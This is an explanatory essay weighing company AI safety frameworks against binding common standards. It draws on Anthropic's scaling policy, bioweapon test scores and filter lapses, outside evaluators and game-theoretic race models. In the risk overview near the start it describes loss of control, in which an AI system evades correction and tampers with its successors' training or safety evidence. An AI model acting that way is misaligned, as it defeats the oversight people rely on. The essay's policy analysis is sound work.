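# Common AI Safety Standards or Company Safety Frameworks: Which Should Regulation Rely On?

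## What company safety frameworks and common standards are

A company safety framework is a document in which one developer of artificial intelligence (AI) states which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do when it finds them. A common standard, whoever writes it, is one set of safety requirements that applies to every developer in a defined class. Both concern frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. So far these companies have managed their models' worst risks mainly through their own frameworks. Lawmakers have to decide whether to build on those frameworks or replace them with a common standard.

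Four of AI's risks are at issue here. The first is that a model helps someone make a biological or chemical weapon they could not have made alone. The second is cyberattack, since a model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. The third is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals its operators did not intend and evades their attempts to correct it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes a near-term form of this, in which a system used inside an AI company tampers with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. The fourth is automated AI research. If models could replace a company's whole research staff, or double the pace of progress, the other dangers might arrive faster than anyone could prepare for them.

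Companies choose which of these dangers to include in their frameworks. For example, Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although the company tests its models' cyberattack abilities and filters their answers on the subject.

### How a framework works

In a company safety framework, the developer describes a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards should begin. It tests each new model to see whether the model has reached that threshold. If it has, the developer applies the safeguards, which are any measures that lower the risk, from filters on the model's answers to protection against theft. Then someone at the company decides whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back.

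Anthropic's policy, for example, has a threshold for "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons, meaning kinds that already exist. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, and the result could be catastrophic. Much of that wording calls for judgement, including how much help is significant and what it should be compared with. Anthropic sets no number, and concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

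The tests appear instead in a separate document for each model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, both released in September, gives the results. For this threshold, the testers mostly used a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, because refusals would hide what it can do. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long planning tasks about acquiring a pathogen, and Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. On virology questions that include images, it scored 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221. It did much worse at designing DNA fragments that would get past the screening at gene-synthesis companies, meeting all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten. Anthropic plans to retire that test because it doubts that a good score means a design would work in a laboratory.

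Specialists also tried to get dangerous help from the model and graded what they got from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median grade was 2. Two chemists rated the model on a par with a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

These scores are only proxies for the threshold, which concerns what a person with a science degree could accomplish in the real world. Anthropic's summary states that the model has the capability, but Anthropic later says the question is hard to settle with full confidence and that it treats its models as over the threshold to be conservative. That is a sensible way to handle doubt, but another developer with the same scores could have decided differently.

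For models past the threshold, Anthropic plans to maintain what it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections. The most important are classifiers, which Anthropic (2026) describes as machine learning models that read users' requests and the main model's answers in real time. They block exchanges that look like weapons work. The company also vets the users it exempts from the classifiers and pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that it gets past the safeguards. Security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the classifiers.

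Alongside its own plan, Anthropic says that every frontier developer at the same threshold should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the product or by stealing the weights. Meeting this standard depends on whether the argument is convincing, so an inspector can't check it off like a list of controls. Anthropic expects to meet the standard itself but doesn't guarantee it, and acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

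The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final judgement on risk and decide what to do with the models. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the management that elects some of the directors. The board and the trust have to give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

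In September, Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, with the filters on. Mythos 5.1 has the same weights and looser filters, and only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it directly. The company rated the remaining catastrophic risk from known weapons as low but not negligible. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November release.

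Safeguards can also change after a release. In August 2026 Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on an earlier model, Fable 5, because they were stopping too much harmless work. This cut the number of blocked exchanges by about 85%, a figure that does not show whether dangerous help became easier to get. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic still barred sensitive work in virology and toxicology. The change was large, yet the policy did not require Anthropic to ask anyone outside the company first.

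### Four choices inside one question

The choice between company frameworks and common standards combines four separate questions: who writes the rule, whom it covers, whether it is binding, and who checks compliance.

A safety framework written by a company can be voluntary or can fulfill a legal duty. Anthropic has one of each. It calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, and it uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its duties under Californian and European Union law. Scholars of regulation call this type of law management-based regulation. It requires a firm to plan for its own risks and follow the plan, but does not fix the plan's content.

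A framework covers the company that wrote it, and a pledge covers whoever signs it. A law can cover every developer above a certain size within its jurisdiction. A national law may also override state laws on the same subject (preemption).

A company can rewrite a voluntary framework when it likes, and Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in under three years. But voluntary frameworks can still have legal consequences. Wildeford points out in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that courts deciding whether a firm was negligent often look at what similar firms do. If most developers adopt a safeguard by choice, the rest may therefore risk being found negligent for omitting it.

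Checking is the hardest of the four to judge from outside. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It responded in part by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six, because it said haste had made them worse. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed a more serious lapse. From May 2025 to April 2026, the bioweapon filters did not run on conversations with the company's contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* put the number of conversations at 133 million. In both cases the public learned of the failure because Anthropic disclosed it, which is to the company's credit, but outsiders still can't tell what a less candid developer would leave out.

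In an external audit, outsiders with access to non-public information check a developer's safety claims. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has already done something close to this. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its February 2026 risk report, and on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public report omits information that an outsider would need.

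Outsiders want more than this on weapons. The group MCNAIR, reviewing the September finding, asked Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties and to conduct independent risk assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the company that its November model falls short of the higher threshold, which covers new kinds of weapons, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have crossed it. An auditor would have the same difficulty, because it is hard to check a decision against a cutoff score that nobody set in advance.

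Real arrangements combine the four choices in different ways. The Seoul commitments are a pledge that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in South Korea, and SB 53 is California's law on frontier AI. Two more examples come from older industries. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers, is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning that an industry funds it to set and enforce rules for its members under government supervision. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is the federal agency that licenses American reactors.

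| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Whom it covers | Is it binding? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary company framework (Anthropic's policy) | The company | That company | No | The company, with some outside reviewers of its choosing |
| Joint voluntary pledge (Seoul commitments) | Governments and companies together | Companies that sign | No | Each signatory reports on itself |
| Law requiring a company framework (SB 53) | Legislators list the topics, the company writes the content | Large frontier developers | Yes | The state's attorney general, who can sue |
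| Industry body's rules (FINRA) | The body, subject to a federal agency's approval | Nearly all firms that sell securities to the public | Yes | The body's own examiners, under the agency's supervision |
| Government licence (nuclear reactors) | The agency | Every operator of a commercial reactor | Yes, with no operation allowed before approval | The agency's inspectors |

In California, a text written by one company can thus have legal force, whereas the Seoul pledge has none even though many companies share it. People who argue for "regulation" against "self-regulation" often have in mind only the top and bottom rows, but much of the practical dispute is about the rows in between.

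### From one framework to a dozen

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. Its central promise was not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The company repeated this promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) but dropped it in February 2026. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

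That same month, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting its own thresholds for when a severe risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risks below those thresholds.

Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 published frameworks around the time of the Paris summit. Wildeford, writing from the summit, remarked that every company seemed to give its framework a different name. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven companies had followed Anthropic by early 2026, and that the frameworks had become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

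Wildeford regards this as the usual way industries acquire safety rules. Early airlines adopted safety practices through their own associations, and federal aviation rules later developed from those practices. On this view, company frameworks and common standards are stages of one process, and the argument is about timing. Wildeford also warns that the process took decades in aviation and that AI may not allow that much time.

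Many people who want a common standard adopted soon see a collective action problem, in which each party gains by acting in a way that leaves all of them worse off. They fear a race to the bottom, where each firm lowers its safety effort because its rivals do or may, and they want a safety floor, a minimum level of care that every developer must meet. Defenders of company frameworks hope for a race to the top, where firms compete on safety to win staff, customers and reputation. Critics of common standards worry about slower innovation and about regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the firms they should constrain. The practical question behind these positions is which of the threshold, the test, the safeguard and the release decision each company should settle for itself, and which a common rule should settle for everyone.

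## The case for letting each company write its own framework

Defenders of company frameworks make four claims. Developers know their own systems better than any outside rule-writer does. Tests and safeguards change faster than rules. A dozen companies trying different approaches will show which ones work. And people put more effort into a plan they wrote than into one a regulator hands them.

Holden Karnofsky, who has made much of this case, worked with METR in 2023 to develop and promote the idea of company frameworks, then joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting of its policy for version 3. Karnofsky therefore has unusual knowledge of the subject and an obvious stake in it. Karnofsky argues that while governments lack regulation strong enough to keep AI's risks low, companies will remove more risk if they can choose their own measures, and lawmakers can later require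 the ones that worked. Karnofsky doesn't believe that frameworks can keep the risks low by themselves, and regrets that governments show so little interest in regulation that could.

### What the company knows

Much of the work on Anthropic's bioweapon filters depended on inside knowledge. By Karnofsky's account, staff had to build the filters into the systems that serve customers, keep those systems running smoothly and cheaply, adapt them as the filters changed, decide on customers' requests for exemptions, and make sure partners offering the models on other platforms used the same filters. A regulator who set these details in advance would probably have got some of them wrong.

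Companies can't publish everything they know, either. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some of the relevant information would help attackers, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company says it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. Karnofsky reports that Anthropic also finds it very hard to learn how well competitors protect their models, or what the models they keep for internal use can do. Writing a detailed standard for the whole industry would require inside knowledge of several companies, which hardly anyone has.

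But knowing a system well doesn't entitle a company to decide how much danger everyone else should live with, which companies do in practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on whether it stated, in terms that outsiders could check, how much risk it would accept. The frameworks usually used words like "severe" or "acceptable", and the company's executives typically made the final decision. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

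A company can also change its safety standard in response to competitors. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* points out that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate that they consider how much risk their models add to the risk rivals' models already pose. A company could therefore weaken its safeguards because a competitor's were weaker. To justify that, it would have to know what the competitor's model can do and how good the competitor's safeguards are, and Karnofsky says Anthropic lacks this knowledge.

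In response to the charge that they judge themselves, companies have begun to bring in outside evaluators, but they still choose who those evaluators are. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced an arrangement with the consulting firm, acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them. Karnofsky adds that many of Anthropic's employees share social circles with the AI safety non-profits that might do the reviewing, and could become major donors to them, so a truly impartial reviewer is hard to find.

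### Room to change course

Anthropic recalls that language models were essentially chat programs when it wrote its first policy in 2023. By early 2026 they could browse the web, write and run code, and take long series of actions on their own. Tests of what models can do have had trouble keeping up. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out how dangerous its models' biological knowledge was, but the results remained ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they end. A law that made that trial the official test would have made every developer rely on evidence about older models.

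A company can revise its own document much faster than a legislature can revise a law, as Anthropic's nine versions show. Karnofsky also argues that a detailed list of safeguards makes sense only where people understand the problem fairly well. That is at least moderately true of the protections Anthropic now uses against known chemical and biological weapons. For more capable models, he says, people can usefully write down much less.

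A company that can improve its own framework can also weaken it, and outsiders can find it hard to tell which it has done. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two companies' frameworks. In February 2025, xAI said it would have outsiders test its safeguards and would notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency. By August, the company had dropped the testing commitment and said only that it "may notify" the authorities. Google DeepMind's second version gave double the 2020–2024 pace as an example of a dangerous acceleration of AI research, and named three internal councils that would oversee decisions. The third version referred instead to "historical rates" and an "appropriate governance function".

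Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the companies may have learned that the old wording was wrong, or may have changed the public text without changing what they do. Neither company gave a clear justification, so outsiders couldn't tell which had happened. Anthropic did explain at length why it dropped its promise to pause, and other companies could publish a similar record of changes and reasons with little effort. The public would then know why a company had weakened its commitments, but publishing the reasons wouldn't prevent the company from weakening them.

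### Twelve frameworks side by side

Companies' frameworks differ in useful ways, so the argument for letting companies experiment is better supported than I would expect from reading any one framework.

Company frameworks scored between 8% and 34% on 65 criteria, with a median of 18%. When Stelling and colleagues combined the best score any company had earned on each criterion, the total came to 54%. G42 has a formal risk committee and promises annual external audits. OpenAI has a standing advisory group on safety, NVIDIA runs safety drills, and South Korea's Naver repeats its tests every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. On 16 of the criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five that lead in model capabilities. When one company adopts a measure, it becomes harder for another to call that measure impractical.

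The frameworks also show lawmakers where companies already agree. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found safeguards on release in all twelve frameworks and protection of model weights in eleven. Nine set capability thresholds, eight gave conditions for halting development, and seven covered how to draw out a model's full abilities during testing.

However, this experiment has no measured outcome. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies promised, and those promises may be ineffective or go unkept. They suggest that companies with weaker models may write ambitious documents partly because they face less pressure to carry them out. Even the best framework scored 20 points below the combined total, so companies have also been slow to learn from each other.

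The gap was widest in governance, meaning who decides, who challenges the decision and who audits it, where the combined best was 75% and the median 20%. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on having an internal auditor, although banks and nuclear operators have long had internal auditors and risk officers. For analysing risk, even the combined best reached only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have failed to adopt known methods of governance, whereas good methods of risk analysis may not exist yet. If so, the argument from experiment is strong for risk analysis but weak for governance, because companies don't need several more years of trials to learn that they should have an internal auditor.

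### What frameworks did inside Anthropic

Karnofsky had three goals for frameworks in 2023. The first was to force companies to prepare safeguards, because falling short of their own public standards would be embarrassing. The second was to try out practices that law could later adopt, and the third was to build agreement about what the risks are and how to reduce them. Karnofsky says a voluntary pause in AI development was never a core goal, although many people assumed it was.

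Karnofsky's best evidence that a framework can force a company to prepare is Anthropic's protection against jailbreaks. Researchers prioritized the bioweapon classifiers largely because the policy called for them. Karnofsky thinks it mattered more that everyone at the company knew leadership had publicly declared the goal, so busy people in other departments cooperated. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something like the policy, but is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

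This was arguably only a partial success. The filters covered a narrow set of dangers, and for most of the first year they did not run on contractors' conversations, a lapse that Anthropic disclosed after Karnofsky wrote. It is also hard to know what Anthropic would have done without its policy.

The policy had mixed effects on security. It led the company to expand its security capacity and to limit how much data could leave its systems at once, which makes it slow to steal anything as large as a model's weights. But Karnofsky worries that this focus drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected against more kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required the company to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from taking the weights, while others thought it required much less.

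Preparation for the next safety level, ASL-4, went worst. Most people understood it to require protection against state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, possibly for years. The goal was so far out of reach that staff lost their earlier urgency. They could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement never took effect.

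The policy also put pressure on the company's judgement of its own models. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, it would have to stop or slow down, which would set the company back badly and, Karnofsky thought, do little for the public. Everyone therefore had a reason to conclude that the model had not crossed the threshold. Karnofsky felt this pressure, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements. A law with the same thresholds would create the same pressure wherever companies ran their own tests, so this evidence counts against both self-assessment and rigid promises.

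Karnofsky concludes from these experiences that commitments work best when they are ambitious but achievable. Rigid commitments can divert effort, because the employees who care most about safety often end up doing the work a framework creates, whether or not it is the most useful work. People who must carry out a measure they think unreasonable may also follow its wording and ignore its purpose. Anthropic's current policy therefore relies on regular risk reports and a public roadmap of goals, on which the company grades itself. Critics can fairly reply that a company lowers its own standards when it sets only goals it expects to reach. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommended that Anthropic reverse the change and restore its commitment to pause.

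Company frameworks were meant to supply practices that laws could adopt, and they have had some success. California, New York and the European Union now require frameworks, though Karnofsky notes that no law has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards. He thinks this is because officials care a great deal about what is feasible without slowing the industry, so they find it easiest to require what companies already do. If he is right, a company that dislikes regulation has a reason to do little, because whatever it does voluntarily may become compulsory.

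Agreement about risk has come more slowly. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. In May 2025 it switched on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer show that the risk was low. Karnofsky wrote that more than nine months later, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, even after a well-funded randomised trial.

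The claim that companies follow their own plans more willingly seems to be true at Anthropic, but Karnofsky says that most of a framework's effect depends on some people inside the company taking it seriously. If a company makes a commitment only to look good, he expects it to change little and to disappear once it becomes burdensome. The Future of Life Institute panel found no procedure at xAI that connected a crossed threshold to a decision about release, so writing its own plan apparently did not make xAI willing to be held to it.

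### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a careful company can change the others by example. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some job candidates choose the company because of it, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

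Amodei acknowledges that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and that the strategy has a drawback. A company has more influence on its rivals when it is in the lead, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

The mechanism is plausible in an industry where a few companies want the same researchers. However, in his account of the conversations, Amodei calls the practice only "X" and names no company that changed course. There is some independent evidence that customers may reward a company for taking a stand. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after it resisted the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model. This doesn't show that rivals copied Anthropic, and the dispute concerned military use and surveillance, not the safeguards in its framework.

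A practice that one company started and others adopted would be better evidence. Frameworks themselves are the usual example, though rivalry with Anthropic can't fully explain their spread. OpenAI published one three months after Anthropic did, and Google DeepMind eight months after, but METR had introduced the idea and governments soon asked for frameworks too. Nine of the twelve companies in METR's 2025 list published theirs only after the Seoul summit. Bioweapon filters may be another example. Anthropic says some other companies have adopted filters similar to the ones it switched on in May 2025, but it doesn't name the companies or give dates.

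The clearest example is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a company with access like an employee's. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to the practice. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 12 September by promising the same (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). On 18 September more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). By then Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft had also made supportive statements, which the letter links to. Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work, and on 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups, including METR.

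That is fast, but the version that spread was weaker than Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than "employee level" access. Apollo Research, one of the four groups, gave its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026): six people for four months, with limits on what they can see and the right to tell the public about those limits. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot because nobody was forcing OpenAI to run it, but judged that it fell short of Altman's pledge.

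The cause is uncertain here as well. By then both companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI presented its pilot as a way to meet that promise. Rivalry probably explains how quickly Altman made his pledge, but it may explain less of what OpenAI finally did.

A strong race to the top should improve safety practices across the industry. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, has a panel of experts grade the leading companies about twice a year. Of the eight companies graded in both winter 2025 and summer 2026, Meta improved, three stayed level and four fell, including OpenAI. Anthropic came first with a C+. Small changes mean little, because the panel grades by judgement and the institute added two indicators between the two rounds. The institute also found that five companies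 had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union, which makes it hard to separate the effects of rivalry from those of law.

Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, accepts that competition can make companies safer, but argues in *Don't rely on a race to the top* (2025) that it doesn't get every relevant developer to adopt safe enough practices. Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic did. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six companies that had signed the Seoul commitments but had no framework in December 2025. Two of them, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had none in July 2026.

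Neither Amodei nor Karnofsky claims that setting an example will be enough to influence such companies. Amodei's November essay also proposes legislation, and Karnofsky agrees with the statement "We can't leave this up to the companies."

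## The case for one standard that binds every developer

Safety work takes time, and a company that delays a model to test it can't be sure its rivals will wait too. Release timing helps determine who leads the market, and if something goes wrong, most of the harm falls on people outside the company. Each company therefore does less safety work than all of them would prefer. A minimum standard that binds every developer would stop careful companies from falling behind.

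Alex Bores, a New York assembly member, sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, he imagines a Company A that spends six months on safety testing and a Company B that spends three, launches first and takes A's customers. In the next round, A cuts its testing to three months, then to two, then to one. Bores also says companies are already shortening their tests, a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

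Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, made a similar case in Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024). He objects that voluntary codes are only as good as their weakest member and that nobody enforces them. He wants companies and civil society to develop uniform standards under government supervision, with penalties for firms that fall short and market rewards for firms that exceed the minimum.

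Bores and Wheeler both use the phrase "race to the bottom", but their proposals differ. The bill that Bores described would require each company to write a safety plan, follow it, report serious incidents and hold back any model that its own tests showed to be unreasonably dangerous. Companies could still set different testing periods in their plans. Wheeler's uniform standards could remove that difference, but only if someone can say how much testing is enough.

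### Harm to outsiders

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) gave an early and careful version of the argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, while all three worked at OpenAI. They note that companies ordinarily make safe products because customers avoid dangerous goods, courts award damages and regulators impose fines. They expect each of these pressures to be weaker for AI.

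Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, so they can't refuse to pay for a risky one. Regulators and developers have much the same difficulty. Some of the harm is also a negative externality, meaning that it falls on people who neither made nor bought the product. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 cars over a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger the driver, who might pay to avoid them, but also pedestrians, who had no say in the purchase.

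With AI, the outsiders could include a large part of society. The harm might be too diffuse for a court to trace to one company, or too large for any company or insurer to pay for. A company can't lose more than it has, so a purely profit-seeking one has little reason to distinguish between an accident that would bankrupt it and one a thousand times worse.

Askell and colleagues assume that AI companies care only about profit so that they can study a bad case. They don't think the assumption is true, and they point out that employees' other motives usually favour caution. But good motives may not outweigh the cost of acting on them. They use Microsoft's 2018 call for governments to regulate facial recognition to show why a company might want regulation. If nobody can hold a firm liable for misuse, safeguards against it can cost the firm more than they earn.

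Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they don't compete by skipping safety trials. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and customers together make unsafe products expensive for the firms that sell them. If so, the remedy for AI is to make carelessness more expensive while letting competition continue.

### The argument in numbers

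Suppose two equally able firms compete for a market worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser. If both are careful or both cut corners, each wins half the time. If only one cuts corners, it finishes sooner and wins 80% of the time. Whether or not it wins, a careful firm has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident, and a firm that cuts corners has a 5% chance. An accident costs the firm 200 and everyone else 2,000. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what the argument depends on.

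If both firms are careful, each expects 50 from the market and loses 2 to accidents (1% of 200), which leaves 48. If only one firm cuts corners, it expects 70 (80 minus 10) and its careful rival expects 18 (20 minus 2). If both cut corners, each expects 40 (50 minus 10).

| One firm's expected payoff | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 48 | 18 |
| Firm cuts corners | 70 | 40 |

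A firm gains 22 by cutting corners whatever its rival does. It gets 70 instead of 48 if the rival is careful, and 40 instead of 18 if the rival cuts corners too. So both cut corners, and each ends up 8 worse off than if both had been careful, while the expected loss to outsiders rises by 160, from 40 to 200.

The gain of 22 is 30 in extra market winnings, all taken from the rival, minus 8 in extra accident costs. The example includes no benefit to anyone from having the technology sooner, a large omission that opponents of common standards would raise first.

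A common rule changes the firms' behaviour if the expected penalty for breaking it exceeds 22. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the fine has to be above 44. If they catch one in ten, it has to be above 220, more than twice what the market is worth. So a legislature that can't pay for inspection will need penalties that may be impossible to collect.

Liability could also deter firms from cutting corners. Doing so adds four percentage points of accident risk, so it stops being profitable once an accident costs the firm more than 750, well short of the full 2,200. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race to build human-level AI, supports a version of this even for risks that could end humanity. It argues that smaller accidents and existential ones would come from the same underlying failure, so a developer that fears paying for smaller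 accidents also has a reason to prevent existential ones. But liability deters only firms that have enough money to fear losing it.

The example also explains why a company might sincerely ask for regulation while racing as hard as anyone. Both firms prefer 48 to 40, but neither can reach 48 alone. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, a public policy professor at the University of Chicago who has modelled the AI race, says in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms may back common rules because the rules relieve the pressure to match careless rivals. A company's support for regulation is therefore weak evidence of either public spirit or a wish to shut out competitors.

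### When trust might be enough

Small changes to the numbers can produce a different kind of problem. Suppose customers and staff desert a firm known to be the only careless one, and it loses 25 as a result. Cutting corners alone now brings 45, less than the 48 from staying careful, so if both firms are careful, neither wants to change. But if both are careless, neither suffers that loss, and a firm that became careful alone would drop from 40 to 18. The firms could therefore settle into either situation and stay there.

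People who believe in a race to the top have this situation in mind. Here, information might achieve what a law would, but it would have to be very credible. Under the decision rule that Askell and colleagues use, a firm compares the expected value of each choice, given the probability *p* that its rival will be careful. Being careful is worth 48*p* + 18(1 − *p*), and cutting corners is worth 45*p* + 40(1 − *p*), so the firm does better by being careful only when *p* is above 0.88.

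A modest penalty greatly reduces the trust needed. If careless firms expect to pay 10, less than half of what the original example required, the threshold falls to 0.48. Enforcement too weak to deter anyone by itself can still give careful firms enough confidence to stay careful.

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation likelier, and each corresponds to a number in this calculation:

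- High trust, meaning a higher *p*.
- Shared upside, meaning more value when everyone is careful (the 48).
- Low exposure, meaning a smaller loss for a firm that is careful alone (a figure above 18).
- Low advantage, meaning less to gain from exploiting a careful rival (the 70, or the 45).
- Shared downside, meaning a worse result when everyone is careless (a figure below 40).

Fines and liability lower the rewards for carelessness, and inspection raises trust. Askell and colleagues also suggest joint safety research, more openness to outside oversight, and correcting firms' mistaken beliefs that their interests conflict. They expect cooperation to be easier when firms face each other repeatedly, since a firm that cheats can expect retaliation later. Very fast AI progress would weaken this threat, because a single round might decide the outcome.

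With the original numbers, if the law binds only one of the two firms, the firm that obeys expects 18 and the other expects 70. A partial rule still does some good, because outsiders' expected loss falls from 200 to 120, but it puts the careful firm at a disadvantage. Foreign companies and models that anyone can download are the most likely to escape a national rule.

### An equal floor in *Racing to the Precipice*

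*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published ten years before the first company framework, models a race between any number of teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

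A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If a rule holds every team to the same safety level *f*, team A beats team B when *c*<sub>A</sub> − *f* is greater than *c*<sub>B</sub> − *f*, where *c* is a team's capability. The *f* cancels, so the more capable team wins however strict the rule is. Suppose A's capability is 0.8 and B's is 0.6. They score 0.6 and 0.4 with safety at 0.2, and 0.1 and −0.1 with safety at 0.7. A wins both times, but the stricter level cuts the chance of disaster from 80% to 30%. If the stricter level binds only A and B stays at 0.2, B wins by 0.4 to 0.1 and the chance of disaster is back at 80%.

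A team that exceeds the minimum standard still lowers its own score. Because the standard protects a firm's competitive position only up to the required level, Wheeler wants extra rewards for firms that exceed it.

In all three versions of the race that Armstrong and colleagues analyze, the most capable team wins when there is no rule. The extra risk the teams take doesn't change who comes first, but they take it because each would lose ground if it alone were careful.

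The versions differ in what the teams know. In the simplest, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also makes winning less safe, and the team already had a 1-in-*n* chance of winning, where *n* is the number of teams. The two effects balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, teams choose complete safety. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises.

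With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking in deciding who wins. In that case only weak teams take safety risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

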